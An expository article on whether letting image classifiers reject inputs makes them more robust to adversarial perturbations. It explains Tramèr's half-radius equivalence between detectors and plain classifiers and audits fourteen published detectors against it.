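# Whether a reject option makes classifiers easier to defend against adversarial perturbations

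## What does it mean for a classifier that can reject inputs to be robust?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true label has not changed. The classifier is usually a neural network that gives each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. One proposed remedy is a classifier with rejection, which may return a special answer, written ⊥, instead of a label. Papers also call this a detector, a selective classifier or a classifier that abstains. A classifier that must label every input is a plain classifier.

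The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they chose, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they studied. Random noise is far less effective. About half of the handwritten digits they tested were still classified correctly after noise had made them hardly readable, while none were after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

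*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. The paper's attack made one network mislabel 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The most obvious rejection rule, declining whenever the network's confidence is low, would have let most of those through.

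### Metrics and radii

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Claims about robustness therefore come with a metric d, which measures the distance between two inputs, and a radius ε, the largest distance the attacker may move an input.

Most work on images uses one of two metrics, the ℓ∞ distance or the ℓ2 distance. Both treat a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any one entry. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

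The most common radius is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ metric. Each entry takes one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so one level is 1/255. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every entry at once, each by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 limits the combined size of the changes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of a little over two levels per entry, but the attacker could instead change a single entry by half the range.

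*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, traces the 8/255 convention to work by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopts both radii for CIFAR-10 and uses 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. These radii are small enough that the true label should not change within them. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might also rotate an image or shift its colours.

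### Three kinds of risk

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, set out the definitions that later work on rejection has largely shared. Let D be the natural distribution of inputs x with true labels y, and call an unaltered input from D a clean input. The risk of a classifier f is its error rate on clean inputs:

$$R(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

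The answer ⊥ never equals y, so a false rejection, meaning the rejection of a clean input, counts as an error. The robust risk at radius ε is the share of clean inputs with at least one point x′ in reach of the attacker on which f does not return the true label:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\exists\, x':\ d(x,x')\le\epsilon\ \text{and}\ f(x')\neq y\,\big]$$

Under this measure a rejection anywhere within the radius is an error too. The robust risk with detection forgives rejections, except on the clean input itself:

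$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\ \ \text{or}\ \ \exists\, x':\ d(x,x')\le\epsilon\ \text{and}\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\big]$$

Both robust measures average over inputs but take the worst case around each one, so if the classifier fails at even one point near an image, that image counts as a failure.

Five invented test images show how the measures can give different results. In the table, the worst answer within the radius is an accepted wrong label if there is one, ⊥ if there is none but f rejects at least one point there, and the true label otherwise.

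| Image | True label | Answer on clean image | Worst answer within ε | Error in risk? | Error in robust risk? | Error in robust risk with detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | no | no | no |
| 2 | dog | dog | ⊥ | no | yes | no |
| 3 | ship | ship | truck | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | frog | ⊥ | ⊥ | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | horse | deer | deer | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | | | | 2/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

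The two robust measures differ only on image 2, where the attacker can cause a rejection but not a misclassification. If the designer widens the rejection rule to catch the altered ship as well, the robust risk with detection falls to 2/5. If the wider rule also rejects the clean cat, the risk returns to 3/5.

Without that penalty on false rejections, a useless program that returned ⊥ for every input would have zero risk, because it would never give a wrong label. With the penalty, its risk is 100%. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a recent paper on detection, describes the same balance, in which a model that may abstain is judged by both the quality of its predictions and the share of inputs on which it decides.

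At a fixed radius, the option to reject can only help, in the following sense. Any input that counts against f under robust risk with detection also counts under robust risk, so for every classifier

$$R(f)\ \le\ R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)\ \le\ R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)$$

A plain classifier is a classifier with rejection that never uses ⊥, and the two robust measures are equal for it. The best classifier with rejection is therefore at least as good as the best plain one. A badly chosen rejection rule can still do harm, as in the clean cat example.

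The table does not show how much rejection helps. Comparing 4/5 with 3/5 overstates the benefit of rejection, because a designer who had to label everything would replace each ⊥ with some label, and near image 2 that label might well be "dog". A fair comparison would use the best plain classifier anyone can build. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The best ordinary model, with no defence, labels 99.5% of clean images correctly. The robust model therefore has a risk of 6.4% on clean images and a robust risk of at least 24.7%. Adding a perfect rejection rule to that model, one that rejected every harmful alteration and no clean image, would reduce its robust risk to 6.4%.

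The gain from rejection can also be measured by holding the risk fixed and asking how much larger a radius the classifier withstands. Tramèr's main theorem shows that this gain is at most a factor of two, assuming unlimited computation.

### Attacks that failed and guarantees that hold

Nobody can compute the robust risk of a large network exactly. At radius 8/255, each entry of a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted values, which makes about 17³⁰⁷² altered images (a number with some 3,780 digits), too many to check one by one. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with size in the worst case.

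Researchers therefore use attacks to bound robust risk from below and certificates to bound it from above. The most common attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the radius, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls the result back if it has left the permitted region. An image counts toward the robust risk if this finds an adversarial example, but a better attack might still succeed where this one fails. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the radius can produce an error, even one from an attack that nobody has invented yet, but a method may fail to certify an image that is safe. If attacks break 25 of 100 images and certificates cover 60, the robust risk on those 100 images is between 25% and 40%, and the status of the remaining 15 is unknown. Researchers can bound robust risk with detection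 in the same way.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attack was well suited to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the agreed limits, such as the radius. For a classifier with rejection, that knowledge includes the rejection rule. The attacker needs a point that f both mislabels and accepts, and an attack designed only to cause mislabelling may produce images that are easy to reject.

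Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack can fail to break a weak defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had nearly all tried adaptive attacks of their own. They mostly used simpler attacks than the designers had, and they reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of a baseline model. A low robust risk measured by attack is therefore provisional, unlike a certified one.

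### Examples and running time

Building a robust classifier takes training data and computation, and a problem that requires few training examples can still require a lot of computation. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error, and its computational complexity is the running time the learner needs.

In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give an extreme case in which the candidate classifiers are all computer programs up to 1,000 bits long. By their formula, about 100,000 examples are enough to find, with high probability, a program whose error is within 0.1 of the best candidate's. But the obvious way to find it is to try all the candidates, and there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. They also point out that a learning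 algorithm can appear fast if it only stores the examples during training and leaves the whole calculation until someone asks for a label. So for a defence against attacks, the time it takes to answer matters as well as the time it takes to train.

When there are infinitely many candidate classifiers, counting them no longer gives a sample complexity, so theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, written d here, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

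The standard first example is a threshold classifier on a line, which gives a number the label 1 if it is at least a cutoff t, and 0 otherwise. The class can produce both labellings of the single point 5, since a cutoff of 4 labels it 1 and a cutoff of 6 labels it 0. For the points 3 and 7, a cutoff of 8 gives the labels (0, 0), a cutoff of 5 gives (0, 1) and a cutoff of 2 gives (1, 1). No cutoff gives (1, 0), because any cutoff that labels 3 as 1 also labels 7 as 1. The same holds for every pair of points, so d = 1.

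Learning a threshold takes few examples, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. If some threshold fits the data perfectly, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bound implies that 74 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% probability. For richer classes, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension d. Sorrell's lecture notes, *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability* (2026), give this dimension as n + 1 for linear classifiers on n input values, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. These bounds apply only to clean inputs. An attacker can increase the number of examples needed, and theorems about learners that may reject often express the increase in terms of d.

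### Why detection looked easier

Detecting an adversarial image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a plain classifier has to recover the right label. Experiments seemed to support this. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported that even simple detection algorithms almost perfectly identify the images produced at radius 8/255 by AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. But AutoAttack's standard objective is to change the label, and it has no term for evading a separate detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them by adapting the attack's objective to each method. Even so, Tramèr wrote in 2022 that researchers largely considered detection the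 easier task.

Whether a classifier that can reject inputs counts as robust depends in part on how rejections are penalized. The classical theory of the reject option, which doesn't consider an attacker, assigns a fixed penalty to every abstention, as *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes. Robust risk with detection treats rejecting a clean input as a full error but doesn't penalize rejecting an altered one, however small the alteration. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to step in. They propose a stratified robust risk that counts rejecting inputs close to the clean one as an error.

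The attacker's powers matter just as much. The definitions above assume an attacker who knows the classifier completely, can alter every input and can pick any point within the radius. A real attacker may be unable to control the direction of the change, or may reach only some of the inputs. The defender may also see the whole batch of test inputs before labelling any of them. An attacker with limited computing time may never find the one bad point near an image, even though that point exists and counts in full towards the robust risk. A defender with unlimited computing time could search the entire neighbourhood of each input before answering, which no practical classifier can do.

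## Why does a robust detector yield a robust classifier at half the radius?

Tramèr proved the factor of two with a pair of constructions. The first turns any detector (a classifier with rejection) that is robust at radius ε into a plain classifier that is robust at ε/2, and the second does the reverse. Neither involves training. Each takes a finished model and adds a search through the points near an input before answering. That search would take far too long to run for images, so the constructions show that these classifiers exist but not that they are usable in practice.

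### From detector to plain classifier

Let f be a detector. The plain classifier g answers an input z, which an attacker may have altered, in three steps:

1. If f accepts z, g returns f's label for z.
2. If f rejects z, g searches the points within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and returns f's label for that point.
3. If f rejects every point within ε/2 of z, g returns a random label.

The theorem states that, in any metric,

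$$R(g)\le R(f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\mathrm{adv}}(g)\le R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)$$

Suppose f is robust with detection on a clean input x with label y, and an attacker moves x to a point z at most ε/2 away. If f rejects z, g searches within ε/2 of z for a point that f accepts. At least one exists, because x is in that region and f accepts x. The search may find a different accepted point, but every point within ε/2 of z is within ε of x, and f gives the label y to every point it accepts within ε of x. So g returns y whichever accepted point it finds.

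The formal proof shows the contrapositive, that if g fails, then f fails. If g is not robust at ε/2 on a clean input x with label y, then it gives a wrong label to some point z with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2. One of the three steps produced that label.

- **f accepts z.** Then f itself gives z the wrong label, and z is within ε of x. So x counts against f.
- **f rejects z, and the search finds an accepted point x′.** Then f gives x′ the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. An attacker with radius ε could have moved x straight to x′, so x counts against f. The proof uses the triangle inequality only here.
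- **f rejects every point within ε/2 of z.** Distance is symmetric, so x is one of those points. Then f rejects the clean input x, which is a false rejection, and x counts against f once more.

Every clean input that adds to g's robust risk at ε/2 therefore adds to f's robust risk with detection at ε, which proves the second inequality. The argument applies to each input separately, so it holds for every data distribution, number of classes and detector. But it depends on the penalty for false rejections, since a plain classifier built from a detector that rejected everything would only guess.

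The construction also does not reduce clean accuracy. Whenever f labels a clean input, g returns the same label, so the two can differ only on clean inputs that f rejects, which already count as errors for f. If f labels 90% of clean inputs correctly, mislabels 4% and rejects 6%, then g labels between 90% and 96% correctly.

### From plain classifier to detector

Now let g be a plain classifier. The detector f returns g's label for z if g gives that label to every point within ε/2 of z, and rejects z otherwise. It therefore rejects a band on either side of g's decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels.

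Suppose g is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x with label y. Then g returns y everywhere within ε/2 of x, so f accepts x and labels it correctly. Next, let an attacker move x to a point z up to ε away, and let m be a point halfway between them, within ε/2 of both. Since m is so close to x, g labels it y. If f accepts z, then g must give z and m the same label, so f returns y. If f rejects z, that is not an error either, because z is an altered input. It follows that

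$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)\le R^{\epsilon/2}_{\mathrm{adv}}(g)$$

This time clean accuracy drops. The detector labels a clean input correctly only if g labels the whole ball of radius ε/2 around it correctly, so the detector's risk on clean inputs equals g's robust risk. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, but the detector built from it for radius 16/255 would label at most 75.28% correctly. On at least 18% of clean images, the detector would reject an input that the model labels correctly.

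Chen and colleagues analysed two-class detectors that reject every input in a band within δε of g's boundary, for any δ between 0 and 1. When rejecting an altered input carries no penalty, their bound requires g to be robust at the larger of δε and (1 − δ)ε. A wide band rejects clean inputs unless they are far from g's boundary, while a narrow band lets an attacker with radius ε move an input across it without being rejected. The requirement is weakest at δ = 1/2, where g must be robust only at ε/2. At δ = 1/4, g must be robust at 3ε/4. They also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for some simple distributions no detector does better.

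The two theorems together give an exact relation. Write P(r) for the lowest robust risk that any plain classifier achieves at radius r, and D(r) for the lowest robust risk with detection that any detector achieves. Then, wherever halfway points exist,

$$D(\epsilon)=P(\epsilon/2)$$

Repeating the constructions doesn't double the radius again, because converting a plain classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε, and then back, gives a plain classifier robust at ε/2.

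### Two classes on a line

Suppose the only clean inputs are the numbers 0 and 4, labeled A and B, and each occurs half the time. A plain classifier that returns A below 2 and B from 2 upward withstands perturbations of every radius below 2. At radius 2, the attacker can move either input to 2. Whatever label a plain classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs, so its robust risk is at least 1/2.

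A detector can accept 0 and 4 and reject every other number. It withstands attacks of any radius below 4, since the attacker can reach only points that the detector rejects or labels correctly. At radius 4, the attacker can move 0 onto 4. If a detector returns B at 4, it mislabels the altered input, and if it returns anything else, it is wrong about the clean input 4. Its robust risk with detection is therefore again at least 1/2, so rejection can double the radius in this example but cannot increase it further.

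One construction converts a detector into a plain classifier, and the other does the reverse. Suppose ε = 3 and the detector accepts only 0 and 4. Given the input 1.2, the plain classifier searches within 1.5 of it, from −0.3 to 2.7, finds 0 and returns A. Given the input 2, it would search from 0.5 to 3.5, find no accepted point and guess, but an attacker with radius 1.5 can't reach 2 from 0 or 4. In the other direction, the plain classifier with its cutoff at 2 yields a detector that rejects everything within 1.5 of the cutoff, from 0.5 up to 3.5. An attacker with radius 3 can move 0 as far as 3, or 4 as far as 1, and the detector rejects both results.

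### Detecting and correcting errors

Engineers have long known the same factor of two from error-correcting codes, which they use to send data over noisy channels. An error-correcting code is a list of permitted words, called codewords, that differ from each other in many positions. The Hamming distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, a code with only the codewords 000 and 111 has a distance of 3 between them.

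If a code's only codewords are 000 and 111, a receiver that only needs to detect errors can reject every other word. This catches one or two flipped bits and fails only when three flips turn one codeword into the other. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest codeword. This works after one flip, since 010 is closer to 000, but two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111. In general, a code whose closest codewords differ in D bits can detect D − 1 errors and correct half that number, rounded down.

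Tramèr likens the detector-to-classifier construction to this nearest-codeword decoding. Clean inputs correspond to codewords, and the attacker's changes to transmission errors. Rejecting an input corresponds to detecting an error, and labelling it anyway corresponds to correcting one.

The comparison with error-correcting codes has limits. In classification, only distances between inputs of different classes matter, because confusing two pictures of cats does no harm. An engineer can also choose codewords that are far apart, while the designer of a classifier has to work with the given data and learn from examples which inputs are clean. A learned detector will be wrong about some inputs, so the theorems compare error rates and don't guarantee perfect recovery.

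When distances are whole numbers, as they are in codes, the theorem can hold but guarantee little. With the codewords 00 and 11, a receiver can detect one flipped bit but cannot correct it, since 01 is equally close to both. A detector for one flip implies a plain classifier for half a flip, which only has to be correct on unaltered codewords.

### Metrics and halfway points

The detector-to-classifier theorem holds in every metric, since its proof uses only symmetry and the triangle inequality. Tramèr also states the classifier-to-detector theorem for an arbitrary metric, but its proof relies on the additional assumption that any two inputs within ε of each other have a point within ε/2 of both.

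In a normed space, the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference, so the average (x + z)/2 is always halfway between x and z. This covers the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances. Chen and colleagues assume from the start that distance is defined this way.

The theorem fails on a space with two points at distance 1, such as the one-bit words 0 and 1. Suppose the points have different labels, each occurs half the time, and ε = 1. An attacker with radius 1/2 cannot change either point, so a plain classifier that labels both correctly has a robust risk of zero. An attacker with radius 1 can turn each point into the other. A detector that labels both correctly then fails on both, and one that rejects or mislabels either point makes an error on that point even without an attack. Every detector therefore has a robust risk with detection of at least 1/2, although the theorem would imply that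 one with zero risk exists.

Digital images fall between these cases because each entry takes one of 256 levels. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, two images differ by at most eight levels in any entry, so there is always an image within four levels of both. At 7/255, there may be no image within 3.5 levels of both, because an entry that differs by seven levels has no whole level that close to both values. This small gap closes if the plain classifier is robust at 4/255 instead of 3.5/255, or if it is also robust on values between the levels.

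### Attackers that no metric describes

A symmetric distance can't describe some attacks. For example, an attacker trying to get past a spam filter may be able to add words to a message but not delete any. The attacker can't reverse these changes, so neither theorem applies.

Suppose the only clean messages are "winner", which is spam, and "meeting", which is not. An attacker can add one word to either and produce a message with both words, so every plain classifier fails against a single addition. A detector that accepts only the two clean messages withstands any number of additions, because adding words to one never produces the other. Rejection therefore increases the robust radius by far more than a factor of two. Now suppose the clean messages are "meeting", which is not spam, and "meeting winner prize", which is. Adding one word to each cannot make them identical, so a plain classifier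 can withstand one addition. Adding two words can turn the short message into the long one, so no detector withstands two.

A more general version of the theorems covers such cases. Let V(x) be the set of inputs into which the plain classifier's attacker can turn x, including x itself. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, write V⁻¹(z) for the inputs that the attacker could have turned into z. If the plain classifier g searches V⁻¹(z) instead of a ball, the three-case proof goes through as before, provided that the detector withstands every replacement of x by a point in

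$$V^{-1}V(x)=\{\,x'\,:\,V(x)\ \text{and}\ V(x')\ \text{have a point in common}\,\}$$

Conversely, a plain classifier g that is robust against V yields a detector that is robust against these replacements, if the detector accepts an input z only when g is constant on V(z). So the detector has to distinguish exactly the inputs that the plain classifier's attacker could perturb to the same point.

When V(x) is a ball of radius ε/2, all these replacements lie within ε of x by the triangle inequality. They include every point within ε of x, because the point halfway between it and x is within ε/2 of both. This doubling of the radius is a special case. For the spam filter, one addition each can make "winner" and "meeting" identical, but no series of additions turns one into the other. Tramèr's theorems also do not cover adversarial patches (stickers on images), because the usual measure of a patch's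 size does not obey the triangle inequality.

### Limits that carry over to detectors

The detector-to-classifier theorem extends many proven limits on plain classifiers to detectors. If every plain classifier has a robust risk of at least β at radius ε, then every detector has a robust risk with detection of at least β at radius 2ε, since a detector with a lower risk would yield a plain classifier with a risk below β at radius ε. Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 instead of 2ε here, which cannot be right, because with clean inputs at 0 and 4 on a line, every plain classifier fails at radius 2 but some detector is perfect at radius 1. The theorem applies only to limits that hold even for classifiers with unlimited running time, because the plain classifier in the proof is so slow.

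*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves one such limit for an invented task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the label with more than 99% accuracy. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η can make every weak feature look as if it came from the other class. A classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

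Tramèr's theorem extends this limit to detectors at radius 4η, but a direct argument shows that it already holds for them at 2η. After the attack, 95% of the +1 inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Clean −1 inputs look the same 5% of the time. A detector that is allowed to be wrong on 1% of clean −1 inputs can reject at most a fifth of the ones that look like this, and must label the rest −1. It cannot distinguish the attacked inputs from these clean ones, so it avoids a wrong label on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of the +1 inputs.

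A reject option adds almost no robustness on this task if clean accuracy has to stay at 99%. A plain classifier can follow the average of the weak features when that average is at least 0.95η away from zero, and the strong feature otherwise. When the number of weak features n is large and η = 60/√n, this classifier labels over 99% of clean inputs correctly. At radius 1.9η, the attacker can almost never push the average past −0.95η on a +1 input, so the classifier still gets about 95% right. The classifier-to-detector construction would double that radius to 3.8η, but the resulting detector would label only about 95% of clean inputs correctly. The construction's loss of clean accuracy is therefore sometimes unavoidable. The relation D(ε) = P(ε/2) compares only the lowest robust risks, so it doesn't guarantee a doubled radius at the same clean accuracy.

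Learning a robust detector takes at least as many training examples as learning a robust classifier at half the radius, because the construction that turns the detector into the classifier uses no training examples of its own. If a method learns a detector from m examples, applying the construction gives a classifier with no reject option, learned from the same m examples.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs form round, normally distributed clouds in n dimensions. For a suitable spread of the clouds, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean inputs. Robustness at ℓ∞ radius ε requires many more examples. Some constant times ε²√n is enough, but with fewer than another constant times ε²√n/log n, every learning method has an expected robust risk of nearly 1/2,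 about the same as always giving the same answer.

A detector robust at radius ε yields a plain classifier robust at radius ε/2. Since the radius is squared in the formula, the minimum number of training examples for a detector is a quarter of the minimum for a plain classifier at the same radius. It still grows almost as fast as √n, while one example remains enough for clean inputs. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for data whose entries are all +1 or −1, but only for linear classifiers. This argument does not extend that bound to detectors, because the plain classifier built from a detector need not be linear.

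Only particular distributions require these extra examples. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) studied learners that must cope with every possible distribution. They proved that, for a class of two-label classifiers with VC dimension d, robust learning then takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their method trains many classifiers, each on a random subset of about half the examples, and takes a majority vote at each point.

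The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers on n values, d is n + 1, so a learner that must handle every distribution needs a number of examples proportional to n even without an attacker. The clouds are an unusually easy case for clean inputs, and the √n examples that robustness requires there are still fewer than n. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound also implies that, if the class contains a plain classifier that is robust at ε, the option to reject reduces the number of examples needed over all distributions by at most a constant factor. Such a classifier, once learned, is also a detector at ε, and a detector needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning because its errors on clean inputs count in full.

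Tramèr also lists a result on conflicts between perturbation types, from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), among those that extend to detectors, but this one needs a qualification. The result concerns attackers with a choice of metrics and uses the task with one strong feature and many weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may total up to 2, can reverse the strong feature but can barely affect the sum of the weak ones.

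The ℓ∞ attack on inputs labelled +1 and the ℓ1 attack on inputs labelled −1 both produce inputs whose strong feature is usually +1 and whose weak features point to −1, and the two groups have exactly the same distribution. Any label that a plain classifier gives such an input is wrong for one group. Averaged over the two attacks, its robust risk is therefore at least 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh also found a milder conflict in practice. Networks they trained against several perturbation types at once usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained against one type.

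A detector can avoid this conflict by accepting an input only if the strong feature and the sum of the weak features have the same sign. Either attack alone reverses one of the signs, so the detector rejects the result. If the weak features together are reliable enough, the detector errs mainly on the 5% of clean inputs where the signs already disagree. Its robust risk with detection is then about 5% against an attacker who may choose either attack for each input. This remains true if both radii double, provided there are enough weak features.

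Tramèr's theorem does not rule this out, because doubling the two radii separately does not cover combined changes. An attacker can make two inputs coincide by applying an ℓ∞ change to one and an ℓ1 change to the other, so the theorem requires a detector that also withstands one change of each type together. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who can split their budget between the two types. The changes available to such an attacker form the ball of a norm, so both of Tramèr's theorems apply. Every plain classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2 against this attacker at radii 2η and 2, so every detector has at least that risk at 4η and 4. At these larger radii, half of each budget is enough to reverse the strong feature and the weak ones together, which makes an input of one class look like an ordinary clean input of the other.

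## Have published detectors delivered what they claimed?

Many published detectors have not performed as claimed. Researchers have broken at least seven of the 14 that Tramèr examined in 2022, and the claims made for most of the 14 should have aroused suspicion before anyone attacked the detectors. The theorem converts a claim about a detector into a claim about a plain classifier at half the radius, which is easier to judge because researchers have a much better idea of how robust plain classifiers can be.

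Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical CIFAR-10 defences. One is a plain classifier with 90% robust accuracy (100% minus the robust risk) at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, and the other is a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. At the time, the best plain classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have doubted the first claim immediately. The two claims are equivalent apart from running time, but the second is harder to judge because few robust detectors have lasted long enough to serve as a benchmark.

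### An audit of 14 detectors

Many papers on detectors don't report the robust risk with detection. They give a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and a false-negative rate (FNR), the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Tramèr combines these with the clean error, the share of clean inputs that the underlying classifier mislabels:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv\text{-}det}}(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}+\text{clean error}$$

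The three rates cover every way an input can count towards the risk, but adding them counts some inputs twice, so the true risk may be lower than the sum.

Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, built a CIFAR-10 detector on a classifier with a clean error of 5%. At a setting that rejected at most 20% of clean images, it accepted at most 19% of the adversarial examples that their attack produced within ℓ2 radius 4. These three rates add up to at most 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. It would be 80% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The theorem then implies that a plain classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at radius 2 exists. The best plain classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that radius.

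The table gives results for all 14 detectors, each named after its designers. Two appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Detector | Metric | Radius ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best plain classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues (2017) | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
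| MNIST | Ma and colleagues (2018) | ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues (2020) | ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues (2017) | ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues (2019) | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu (2019) | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
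| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues (2019) | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues (2018) | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues (2019) | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues (2018) | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu (2019) | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues (2019) | ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
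| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues (2019) | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The claimed figures are lower bounds because they come from the formula. For 12 of the 14 detectors, all but Roth's and Jha's, they exceed what the best plain classifier achieved at half the radius.

Tramèr's abstract describes all 12 as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which overstates some of them. The claim by Miller and colleagues does imply a very large advance, from 30% to 75% at ℓ2 radius 1.45. But the implied gain is only two percentage points for Yu's detector, four for Grosse's and seven for Feinman's. The ImageNet comparisons also rely on networks from 2019, which were not an especially demanding standard.

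The claim by Raghuram and colleagues on MNIST is impossible because they used a radius of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that radius can often replace a 3 with a real image of an 8. If the detector labels the 8 correctly when it is clean, it will give the same label when the image is an attack on the 3, and so fail to stop the attack.

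### What the audit proves

In the other cases, the theorem implies that if the claim is true, a particular plain classifier is more robust than any known one. This does not show that the claim is false. Tramèr's construction completely specifies the classifier, which is slow but needs no more training data than the detector did.

In the audit, Tramèr may also attribute stronger claims to some papers than the detectors' designers intended. Most of the papers measured the false-negative rate against a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats the result as an estimate of the worst case. A designer who claims only to catch those attacks has made no claim about robust risk, so the theorem does not apply.

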